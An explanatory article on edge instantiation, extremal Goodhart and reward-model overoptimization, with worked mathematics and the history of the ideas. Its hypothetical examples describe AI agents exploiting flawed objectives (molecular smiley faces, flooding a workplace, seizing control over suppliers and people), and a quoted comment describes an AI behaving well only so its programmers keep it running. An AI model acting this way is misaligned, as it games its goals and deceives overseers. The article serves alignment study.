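# Edge instantiation, extremal Goodhart and reward-model overoptimization compared

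## What are the three ideas and where did they come from?

Edge instantiation, extremal Goodhart and reward-model overoptimization are concepts from AI safety research about the gap between what people want from a system and the measure it optimizes. Edge instantiation is the hypothesis that the best-scoring way to satisfy a stated goal tends to be a strange extreme that nobody intended. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the correlation between a measure and a goal breaks down at extreme values. Reward-model overoptimization is an effect that researchers at OpenAI measured in language models in 2022. As they optimized a model against a learned score, its quality by a better standard rose and then fell.

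Extremal Goodhart and reward-model overoptimization both come from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an explanatory post from April 2022, opens with the popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Edge instantiation came separately, from speculation about what a very capable machine would do with a badly stated goal.

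### Proxies, reward models and the amount of optimization

The true goal is what the designers want, and the proxy is the score or goal that the system optimizes instead. OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot that should answer helpfully. Judging helpfulness properly requires a person to read each answer and check its claims, which costs far too much to do at every step of training. The company therefore trains a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict human judgements, and trains the chatbot to score highly on those predictions.

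To build one, developers take a language model and attach a small output layer, so that the network returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Training then adjusts the network so that preferred answers tend to score higher. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, the standard version converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

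P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. If the person chose A, the training loss for this pair (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice) is 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the scores more to correct them. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73% because the prediction depends only on the difference, so a reward model's scale has no natural zero. The network will also return a number for any text, including text unlike the answers that people compared.

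A language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The base policy is the language model before anyone optimizes it against the reward model. There are two common ways to optimize it.

Best-of-n sampling, the simpler method, draws n answers from the base policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. In one of Lambert's worked examples, four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-4 returns the first. The language model itself does not change. Although the method is crude, it can compete with more elaborate ones. OpenAI found that best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning in WebGPT, a question-answering system that browsed the web.

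Reinforcement learning changes the model, which is called the policy. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. If answers A and B start out equally likely and A scores higher, repeated updates might lead the policy to produce A nine times in ten. Each update starts from the already altered policy, so the policy can become very different from the original.

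Researchers need some measure of how far, and the usual one is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For every possible answer, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

KL = Σ new(y) × log(new(y) / old(y))

Using natural logarithms, which give a result in nats, the move from 50/50 to 90/10 is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. A policy that always produced A would give log 2, or about 0.69 nats. That is the maximum in this toy case, since the base policy already produces A half the time.

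A policy can reach a large KL divergence from the base policy only by favoring answers that the base policy rarely gives. OpenAI describes a special case in which optimization means sampling from the base policy until an answer falls in a chosen subset. The KL divergence is then the negative logarithm of the subset's probability under the base policy. It is 4.6 nats for a subset with a probability of one in a hundred, and 13.8 nats for one in a million.

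For best-of-n there is an exact formula, and it follows in a few lines. Rank all the base policy's answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that interval. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. Substituting this density into the definition gives log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so, as long as no answers tie,

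KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-4 thus comes to 0.64 nats, best-of-1,000 to 5.9 and best-of-60,000 to about 10. Each doubling of n eventually adds only about 0.69 nats. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to decline.

Practitioners often call KL divergence a distance, which Lambert concedes in *Q&A 2*, a follow-up to a lecture course, is imprecise because the measure is asymmetric. Swapping the old and new policies in the example above changes the value from 0.37 to 0.51. A more practical limitation is that KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, and a policy can change a great deal in ways that have nothing to do with the reward.

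It also appears in the training objective. Lambert gives the usual form as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where the developers choose β. The policy that maximizes this multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With the earlier scores of 2 and 1, and A and B equally likely at the start, β = 1 gives A a probability of 73%. Halving β raises it to 88%, and with no penalty the optimal policy always produces A. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy can be optimized for reward, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

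The standard recipe in 2022 had three steps: teach a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human comparisons, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Leading models in 2026 go through many more rounds of training, according to Lambert, and much of their reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Learned reward models are still used alongside such checks. DeepSeek's recipe for its R1 reasoning model, for instance, ends with a stage that combines the two.

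### Where the three ideas came from

Edge instantiation goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes a class of failure called perverse instantiation. EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* defines this as an AI satisfying its goal in a way contrary to its programmers' intentions. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to the book, summarizes the stock example of an AI that makes people smile by manipulating their facial muscles directly.

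Perverse instantiation is a broad category, and Arbital, a wiki of explanatory articles, narrowed it in two stages. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes cases where a programmer pictures a pleasant way to achieve a high score, and the AI finds an option the programmer hadn't considered that scores higher. This surprise can be of any kind. In *Edge instantiation*, the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) proposed more specifically that "for most utility functions we might try to formalize or teach", the maximum will sit at an edge of the solution space that looks to people like a "weird extreme". A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and the solution space is the set of everything the agent could do. His examples include a universe full of microscopic smiling faces and a flooded workplace where somebody wanted one cauldron filled.

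The 2016 date is from the article's last edit, in March, so the idea may be somewhat older. Yudkowsky counts the hypothesis as true only if edge instantiation turns out to be a practically important problem for advanced agents and comes back after most naive attempts to correct it. He does not claim that it is unsolvable, and he expects it to be much less severe in agents that are not advanced. A single odd result from a weak system would therefore be little evidence for the hypothesis, and good behavior from a weak system would be little evidence against it.

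Extremal Goodhart comes from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted on 30 December 2017. Garrabrant (2017) argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail under optimization, which involve noise, extreme values, mistaken causes and adversaries. The extremal kind arises because situations in which the proxy is extreme may differ greatly from the ordinary ones in which people observed its correlation with the goal. One of his examples is the human taste for sugar. For our ancestors, who had little sugar, eating it was correlated with nutrition and survival. People who can have as much as they like eat far too much and become less healthy.

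The following year, Garrabrant and David Manheim turned the post into a paper. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In the extremal case, selection on the proxy pushes the system into a region "where old relationships no longer hold". They were considering economic regulation and public policy as well as machine learning, and the definition applies even without a powerful agent or a computer, as long as the proxy tracked the goal somewhere to begin with.

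By 2022, people who trained language models on human feedback had often seen the proxy and the true goal diverge. Nobody had measured the effect carefully, because doing so would have taken a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), all at OpenAI, used a large reward model in place of the human judges. They trained other, mostly much smaller, reward models on its labels and used these as the proxies. They then used the large model's score, which they called the gold score, to measure how well the optimized policy was "really" doing at every stage. The paper appeared in October 2022 and was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning the following July.

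They found that the gold score first rises and later falls as optimization against the proxy continues, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. Overoptimization means optimizing past the point where the gold score, or the true goal, stops improving. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may raise the proxy score as much on new prompts as on old ones, but the proxy score no longer tracks quality.

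The gold score serves as the true goal within the experiment, but it is also a stand-in. Gao and colleagues point out that their design captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. If human judges approve of answers that only look right, this kind of experiment will not show it.

### Two questions about their relation

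The three ideas are easy to confuse because they all describe a good score with a bad result, but they are different kinds of thing. Edge instantiation is a hypothesis about where the maxima of most stated goals lie, and it could be false. Extremal Goodhart is a mechanism that may or may not have caused a particular failure. Overoptimization is a curve measured on particular models under particular conditions, and the measurement holds regardless of what explains it.

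This makes it hard to infer one from another without further argument. A falling gold score shows that the policy got worse by the gold model's standard. The score alone doesn't identify the mechanism or show whether the policy's answers became bizarre or just rather long and a bit too confident. A policy 10 nats from its starting point also hasn't necessarily reached the maximum of anything. Best-of-60,000 sampling moves a policy about that far, but it finds only the highest-scoring of 60,000 answers, which may be far from the highest-scoring text possible.

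Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to interpret their curves. Yudkowsky's article predates both works and never mentions Goodhart's law, so its relation to them has to be argued for. It is still open whether edge instantiation, extremal Goodhart and reward-model overoptimization are the same phenomenon, and whether the measurements on language models confirm Yudkowsky's hypothesis or show only a milder, related effect.

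## Why would the best solution to a stated goal be an extreme one?

### Counting smiles

The best-known example of edge instantiation began as a proposal for making AI safe. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a visualization researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that laws could not reliably constrain a machine far more intelligent than people, because laws are ambiguous and such a machine might look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Simple machines would learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex ones, so that human happiness reinforced their behavior and unhappiness discouraged it.

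In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky objected that a neural network might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling person. A superintelligent machine that used this network for its values might then cover the galaxy in molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found this contradictory because the machine would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

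Yudkowsky (2006) answered in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, that the mistake looks stupid only by comparison with what the programmers wanted. His later blog post *Magical Categories* separates two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. Seeing that two pictures differ requires only the pictures, but deciding whether both count as smiles requires a rule, and many rules fit the same training examples. If the examples consist of smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car, a rule that accepts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits the examples as well as a rule that rejects those faces.

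Hibbard was right that capable systems would be able to distinguish a happy person from a molecular smiley face, as language models in 2026 can. But that ability doesn't determine which of the two a given score rewards.

The 2006 exchange concerned classification. Yudkowsky's 2016 article on edge instantiation added an argument about counting, which explains why a machine would choose the strangest of the things that count toward its score. Suppose an agent's goal is to produce as many smiles as possible from 7,000 kilograms of matter. That is enough for 100 people of 70 kilograms each, and so 100 smiles, or for a million 7-gram plastic badges, each with a face on it. It is also enough for about 3.5 × 10^26 smiley faces of 1,000 carbon atoms, which would weigh about 2 × 10^−23 kilograms each.

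If M is the stock of matter and m is the mass of one smile, the number of smiles is M/m. Halving m always doubles that number, so the maximum is at the smallest object that still counts as a smile. Maximizing the number of smiles therefore drives their size to an extreme, even though size isn't part of the goal.

Setting a minimum weight would not make people the best solution. If every smile had to weigh at least 1 kilogram, the best solution would be 7,000 objects of exactly 1 kilogram each, which is 70 times as many smiles as 100 people would provide.

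Maximization makes the problem worse than ordinary ambiguity would. An agent that picked at random from everything that might count as a smile would surprise its designers now and then, but one that maximizes the number of smiles would pick an extreme case every time.

Hibbard had similarly warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because doing so might reinforce behavior that killed unhappy people. If five people rate their happiness at 9 and five at 3, the average is 6, but it rises to 9 if the second group dies.

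### Variables that the goal leaves out

An objective may depend on only some of the variables that a system can affect. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimizing such an objective "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that maximizes human safety and so reduces human freedom to zero.

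Russell's observation holds often, but not always, because optimization pushes on an omitted variable only when changing it helps the objective. Making each smile smaller leaves matter for more smiles, so optimization shrinks them. The color of the faces may not affect the count, in which case optimization doesn't push it in any direction. The observation therefore depends on trade-offs, which are common because time, energy, matter and attention are limited.

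Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the observation into theorems. Their model describes the world by L numerical attributes, and a human wants more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a constraint limits which combinations are feasible, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. The human gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its highest feasible value or gets as close to it as possible.

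Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose that the system starts with 1 for each of these and 7 for each of the others:

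| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the trade raises true utility, because revenue and engagement were low. True utility peaks when all four attributes are equal. By the third row it is back at its starting value, and it falls by almost 2 points as the proxy gains its last 0.14 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the result for every pair of attributes that the designers might have rewarded, and optimization eventually did net harm in every case.

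Their first theorem covers a robot that settles into a final state. If the proxy increases with every attribute it includes, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed room to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher proxy score, so it would not yet be in its final state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome need not be bad, since the floor may be tolerable. In the table the floor is zero, and the final state is only modestly worse than the first.

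Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. In an example with two attributes, the proxy is x, the designers forget y, and x + y can be at most 10. True utility is −(2^−x + 2^−y), so each extra unit of an attribute helps less than the one before, and each unit removed hurts more. Starting from x = 0 and y = 10, utility is about −1. It improves to −0.06 at x = 5 and returns to −1 at x = 10. It falls to −32 at x = 15, where y = −5, and to −1,024 at x = 20, where y = −10. From there, each further unit of x roughly doubles the damage.

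The outcome now depends on how far y can fall. With a floor of 0, utility ends at −1, which is where the human started. With a floor of −10, it falls to −1,024. For any level of utility, however bad, the robot will end up below it if the floor is low enough.

The other condition concerns the human's preferences and the constraint together. For any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Here, this means roughly that the state can't keep changing in one direction forever without becoming either impossible or worse than that level. The condition would fail if true utility were x + y, because the robot could trade y for x indefinitely while utility stayed at 10. Diminishing returns prevent such trades from continuing indefinitely without loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if the utility gained per unit of room used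 falls toward zero as an attribute grows and two technical requirements are met.

In the model, unlimited loss is guaranteed if and only if these conditions hold, and the guarantee applies to any optimization algorithm that eventually maximizes the proxy. This makes Russell's "often" more precise. It also shows that driving a forgotten variable to an extreme causes great harm only if that variable can fall a long way.

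The model is still a simplification because its proxy ignores the omitted attributes completely, whereas a chatbot's reward model scores the whole answer, and that score may depend at least weakly on most of what people care about. A weak dependence may not be enough. If the proxy in the two-attribute case were x + 0.01y, each unit moved from y to x would still raise it by 0.99, and the robot would behave as before. The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps optimizing without limit and is free to change anything. If the robot leaves the omitted attributes as it found them, the loss disappears. The theorem doesn't show whether objectives like these lead to catastrophe outside a model, which is the subject of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026).

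### The cauldron and its patches

Yudkowsky uses a version of the sorcerer's apprentice to argue that designers can't fix the problem by simply adding the missing variable or asking for less. Someone who has four buckets of water in mind tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, and the agent floods the workplace. In the simplest version, the agent's utility rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four.

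The owner might then forbid the agent from moving more than 50 kilograms of material. Four 10-liter buckets of water weigh about 40 kilograms, so the agent can still carry out the intended plan. But the limit covers only what the agent itself moves. It can build other agents while moving less than 50 kilograms, and these can build still more agents, which flood the workplace.

A more promising fix is to stop rewarding extra water by giving the agent a utility of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. But the agent can't be certain that any plan will work, so it compares plans by expected utility, which here equals the probability of success. Pouring four buckets might have a 99.9% chance of success. Building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks or somebody removes the water, might raise this to 99.99%. The agent would then choose the second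 plan, even though its expected utility is only 0.0009 higher.

Any real cost would outweigh such a small margin. If the utility function subtracted even 0.01 for a flooded floor, the agent would pour four buckets and stop. The argument again depends on omitted variables, because the utility function contains nothing about the floor or anything else the helpers might damage. The owner can add a term for the floor, but would still have to think of everything else that needs one.

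*dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reaches the same result for a goal with an ordinary target. An agent that maximizes the number of widgets it makes has a reason to take over the world. An agent that should make 15 widgets seems not to, since an efficient factory makes 15 already. Let its utility be −(v − 15)², where v is the number produced. Its expected utility is then

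−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

A factory that averages exactly 15 widgets makes the second term zero, but breakdowns and late deliveries leave some variance. If the variance is 4, expected utility is −4. Spare capacity and control over suppliers might cut the variance to 0.01 and raise expected utility to −0.01. The agent therefore has reason to make the variance extremely low, even though the number of widgets stays ordinary, and it again benefits from more control over the world, including over people who might interfere.

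Unlike these two agents, which still maximize something, a satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, for example one with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Pouring four buckets passes, but so does flooding the room, so the outcome depends on how the agent comes up with plans and which acceptable one it takes. Yudkowsky argues that some earlier step may favor the flood. For instance, the part of the agent that suggests plans might try to use as little disk space as possible, and the flooding plan might take up less. The satisficer might also build a second agent to do the job. A maximizer would be good enough, and the satisficer's rule doesn't require it to build another satisficer.

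This last argument is weaker than the others. The 0-or-1 agent has a reason to prefer the extreme plan, but the satisficer only has no reason to reject it. A satisficer that considers ordinary plans first would pour four buckets and stop. Yudkowsky's case shows that a satisficer can choose an extreme plan, but not how often it would.

One repair to the smile goal would be a recognizer that accepts every human facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. Yudkowsky predicts that a superintelligence would then wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. In 2004 Hibbard suggested that expressions of human agreement should correct the machine's definition of happiness. By the same reasoning, the machine would mass-produce whatever it classified as people agreeing.

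In each of these cases, a ban removes some options and leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. If the score rose steadily toward the banned options, the best remaining option is likely to be right next to them. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. Similarly, a score that increases steadily in one direction across a polygon always has a maximum at a corner. Cutting off that corner creates new corners, and the maximum moves to one of them.

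The parallel also shows that a patch would work if it gave the score a peak in the interior, where the intended solution lies, because the agent would gain nothing by moving outward from there. To get such a peak, the designers have to include everything that matters to them in the score and weight it roughly correctly.

### What the hypothesis assumes and predicts

Edge instantiation requires a search wide enough to include an extreme option that the programmer overlooked. An example on Arbital comes from a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding an AI for finding ever better ways to compress its sensory data. Schmidhuber expected the AI to take up science and art, which find patterns in the world. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, suggested that the AI could instead have a device encrypt long strings of ones or zeros so that they looked random, and then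 reveal the key. The AI could then compress each string to almost nothing, and could repeat the process indefinitely. Schmidhuber had presumably not thought of this because he was looking for good things that the goal might encourage.

The hypothesis also needs a step that ranks options by score and takes the top one, or something close to it. It assumes that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine prefer what its designers meant. This is part of the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Hibbard's reply in 2006 came close to denying it, by treating a machine that acted on the wrong meaning as unintelligent. The hypothesis also assumes that human values are complicated. If they were simple, programmers could write them down in full, and the highest-scoring solution would be what people wanted, however extreme.

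From these assumptions Yudkowsky's article draws several predictions about how agents will behave as they become more capable:

1. A weak agent's solutions will mostly look normal, because the extreme ones are out of its reach. An agent that can't build molecular machinery has to make people smile by pleasing them.
2. The same goal will lead to stranger solutions once the agent has more options or searches more widely.
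3. Those solutions will be extreme. People will see them as very unnatural examples of what they asked for, or as no example at all.
4. If the designers forbid one extreme solution, the agent will usually find another.
5. Patches that work on a weak agent will fail on a strong one.

Yudkowsky wrote in an email to Hibbard that training doesn't correct the problem in advance, because a young AI can't yet make molecular smiley faces, so nobody marks them as wrong. Once it can make them, the smiles far outweigh its trainers' frowns. A reader commenting on *Magical Categories* argued that if utility is proportional to the number of smiles, the few that an AI gets by pleasing its programmers are worth almost nothing compared with those it could make later. An AI that understood this would behave well mainly so that the programmers kept it running.

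Good behavior from a weak agent is little evidence either way, so an informative test would keep the goal fixed, make the agent more capable, and see whether its best solutions become bizarre. The third prediction is the most distinctive because many theories allow that optimizing an imperfect score will eventually make results somewhat worse, but edge instantiation implies that the results will be recognizably strange.

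### Does an agent have to search for the maximum?

The main objection, made by some AI safety researchers, is that intelligent agents don't have to rank plans and aim for the one with the highest evaluation. They agree that building an agent with that aim would be a terrible idea, because some possible plans will score well only by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation, and the agent would be looking for them. They think the problem is much the same for a modest goal, such as picking five flowers, as for the whole of human values.

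People mostly don't search every possible option for the one they would rate highest. Someone who wants a restful holiday compares four or five trips and books the one that seems best. They use their judgment to choose a trip, but their aim is to rest, so they don't look for the brochure that would impress them most, and they would avoid an agency whose brochures they knew were misleading. On this view, a capable AI that cared about an outcome would have the same reason to avoid plans that merely fooled its own estimates, since those plans wouldn't bring about the outcome. Its values would not have to give the right answer in every imaginable situation, because it would not be searching for the situations in which they failed. A high reward during training also doesn't necessarily make reward the system's aim. It may just strengthen whatever behavior came before it.

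Yudkowsky's article had already given part of an answer in its discussion of satisficers, where it noted that a single maximizing stage anywhere in the process can be enough to produce an extreme solution. If a booking site picked the five trips by ranking a million offers by how often people click on them, most of the selection took place before the traveler compared anything, and it was based on clicks. The traveler can't do much by choosing carefully among the five if they are all bad.

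An agent can look moderate overall and still contain strong optimization, but that optimization need not lead to harm. A planner that saves disk space might just as easily prefer the four-bucket plan because it is short. The outcome depends on what the stage ranks by, how many options it ranks, and whether any of them are dangerous. Some methods also select less aggressively, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options instead of taking the best.

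The objection also has a gap. People want powerful AI largely so that it will find solutions they would not have thought of, and a handful of ordinary plans will rarely include those. Some process has to generate unusual plans and select the good ones, and if its target is slightly wrong, the original problem returns. An agent that cares about the right outcome might avoid this, but making an agent care about exactly the right outcome is also hard.

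The objection shows that a sufficiently intelligent agent won't necessarily go to extremes. Still, a system that searches widely and picks the option with the highest score is likely to produce an extreme solution if the score leaves out some of what matters. Both sides largely accept this, but they disagree about whether capable AI systems will work this way.

The usual ways of optimizing a language model against a reward model only partly resemble a maximizer searching a wide range of options. Best-of-n sampling has an explicit maximizing step, whether or not the language model itself maximizes anything, but its search is narrow. Reinforcement learning has no such step, but its repeated updates can eventually make an answer common even if the base policy would almost never have produced it.

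## Why does a proxy stop tracking a goal at extreme values?

A goal that leaves out something important can go wrong as soon as a capable agent pursues it. In extremal Goodhart, a proxy can fail even though it tracked the goal in every earlier check, because those checks covered only ordinary cases.

### Height, sugar and wind

Height is a fair guide to basketball ability among ordinary people, whose height comes from causes that leave their legs working. Extending that trend to Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 meters (8 feet 11 inches), would have greatly overestimated his ability. Hardly anything produces a height of 2.72 meters, and the pituitary disorder that produced Wadlow's also disabled him. He needed leg braces to walk, had little feeling in his legs and feet, and died at 22. Garrabrant added this example to his 2017 post after a reader suggested it in the comments.

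A commenter objected to Garrabrant's example, the human taste for sugar, arguing that the taste had accurately guided our ancestors to calories they badly needed, and that evolution had merely failed to give the appetite an upper limit. On this view, extending a trend too far is a different mistake from trusting a bad proxy. Garrabrant replied that this was exactly what he meant, since people had made sugar plentiful because they liked it. He agreed that a mismatch between old and new conditions is not always a case of Goodhart's law, but said it is one when conditions differ because the proxy is large, and the proxy is large because somebody optimized it.

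Basketball also illustrates the other three types:

- Regressional Goodhart: a scout who selects on height alone gets players who are less good than their height suggests, since height is only part of ability. A random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play well, but not at a professional level.
- Causal Goodhart: a team buys its players high-heeled shoes. They become taller, but they play worse and injure their feet.
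- Adversarial Goodhart: young players learn that scouts want height, and lie about theirs.

Garrabrant considers regressional Goodhart by far the most benign type, because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet if no other type is present. The scout should still prefer the seven-footer to someone of average height. Under extremal Goodhart, however, a higher proxy value can mean a worse option past some point.

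Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two types. In the first, model insufficiency, the same rule holds everywhere, but people have learned only an approximation of it. Suppose the goal's true value at x is x − 0.01x³. Between 0 and 1, the second term never exceeds 0.01, so an analyst with data only from that range might reasonably ignore it and use x as the proxy. At x = 5, the true value is 3.75. It peaks near x = 5.8, returns to zero at x = 10 and falls to about −5.3 at x = 12, while the proxy keeps rising.

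In a change of regime, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some point. For example, wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the air that the ground directly affects, so someone could know the lower relationship exactly and still be wrong about the upper one. The change can also be in the measurement. If an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, a reading near its limit will come with more damage than the usual relationship predicts.

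The distinction matters for prevention because very precise data from the ordinary range might reveal model insufficiency, such as a missing small cubic term, but may not reveal a change of regime. For example, even unlimited data from near the ground may not show what happens above the boundary layer. Wadlow's case looks like a change of regime, because a disease had taken over from normal growth. Sugar is probably closer to model insufficiency, since the same body processes both small and large amounts.

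### A correlation inside a circle

Garrabrant also gave a mathematical example. Each option is a point with a proxy value and a true value. The two values are correlated, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No option lies outside a circle around the origin.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 5, the circle excludes only about one point in 5,000, so it barely affects the population. For most of the range, the average true value is 0.8 times the proxy value. The line through these averages meets the circle at a proxy value of about 3.9 and a true value of about 3.1. But the possible option with the highest proxy value is the rightmost point of the circle, (5, 0), where the true value equals the population average.

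Someone who draws options at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value will approach that point very slowly:

| Proxy value | Average true value at that proxy value | Draws needed, on average, to find one this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 44 |
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 800 |
| 3.7 | 2.7 | 19,000 |
| 4.0 | 2.6 | 180,000 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 130 million |
| 4.9 | 0.9 | 45 trillion |

The average true value peaks before the line reaches the circle because the circle first removes the points above the line, which are better. Beyond a proxy value of 3.9, only points below the line remain.

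The last figure is so large because two rare events have to coincide. Without the circle, about one draw in 2 million would have a proxy value above 4.9. Its true value would usually be around 3.9, but it has to be below 1 to fit inside the circle. That is nearly five standard deviations lower than expected, which again has a chance of about one in 2 million. Multiplying the two chances gives roughly one in 4 trillion. The circle also narrows as the proxy value rises from 4.9 to 5, which makes such draws about twelve times rarer still.

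Best-of-45-trillion sampling has a KL divergence of about 30 nats from the original distribution. Best-of-60,000, at 10 nats, would typically reach a proxy value of about 3.9, where the average true value is still 2.6. A person who tried only sampling could easily conclude that the proxy was safe to optimize.

A direct maximizer behaves differently. If it starts from an ordinary option with a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 0.8, and increases only the proxy value, the true value stays at 0.8 until the maximizer reaches the circle at a proxy value of 4.94. It then moves along the circle to (5, 0), where the true value is 0. It never passes through the region where options have a true value of 2.7. The correlation describes which pairs of values tend to occur together in random draws, and it doesn't imply that raising one value will raise the other.

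In this example, the final point is useless but no worse than a random draw. Whether maximization does harm depends partly on what the optimizer started with. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates this with a two-attribute version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. Maximizing x again drives y to its floor, here 0, and leaves a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each (a total of 6), but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each (a total of 4).

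### Why the correlation gives no warning

A correlation is an average over a whole population, so rare extreme cases have little effect on it. In the same cloud of points without the circle, suppose the 1 in 10,000 points with the highest proxy values all had a true value of −3, which is among the lowest 0.2% of the population. The correlation would fall only from 0.800 to 0.798. A random sample of a thousand points would probably include none of the altered points, but the point with the highest proxy value out of a million would almost certainly be one of them.

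Measuring the correlation between proxy and true value among high scorers alone may not reliably detect the problem, because selecting high scorers can itself lower the correlation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a proxy that equals the true value plus an independent error. It proves that when the true value and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation within the top fraction shrinks toward zero as the fraction gets smaller, though extremely slowly. For an overall correlation of 0.8, it is about 0.38 in the top 1% and 0.29 in the top 0.01%. Errors with heavier tails can make it negative.

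In the bell-curve case, however, the decline in correlation is harmless. It happens because the top proxy values are nearly equal, so error accounts for more of the variation. The average true value still increases with the proxy, so the highest scorer remains the right choice. Inside the circle, the average true value starts to fall once the proxy passes 3.7. Telling the two cases apart requires data from the extreme range, showing how the average true value changes as the proxy increases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accordingly recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures it will guide, while noting that stronger optimization doesn't always reduce performance.

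*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski, compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional error is present from the start, so people can estimate it and allow for it. Extremal failure may not appear under weak optimization. The paper suggests that regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial Goodhart appear in roughly that order as optimization gets stronger. People who have dealt with one type may therefore still encounter the next.

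### Drawing samples and climbing

The circle example makes sampling look much gentler than direct maximization, but Garrabrant came to doubt that sampling was a good model of optimization in general. He raised this in the LessWrong question *how does gradient descent interact with goodhart*. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, repeatedly finds and makes the small change that would improve the score most. Garrabrant suspected that human approval would remain a fair guide to human values even among a large number of sampled plans, but that a local search such as gradient descent might find ways to win approval without improving the plan much.

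Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and another participant at a workshop with Garrabrant tested the idea on small neural networks. One network represented the true goal, and a second, trained to imitate it from 50 points, served as the proxy. They drew a million random points and moved each one 50 steps uphill on the proxy. The moved points scored consistently lower on the true goal than random points with the same proxy score. As a check, they also picked the best of 100 random points. These were no worse than other random points with the same proxy score, as theory predicts.

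Training the proxy to match the true function's slopes instead of its values reversed the result. Points found by climbing then had higher true values than random points with the same proxy score. Climbing follows the proxy's slopes, so it makes sense that errors in those slopes would affect it most. The experiment used toy functions, but it shows that two methods can reach the same proxy score and get different true values.

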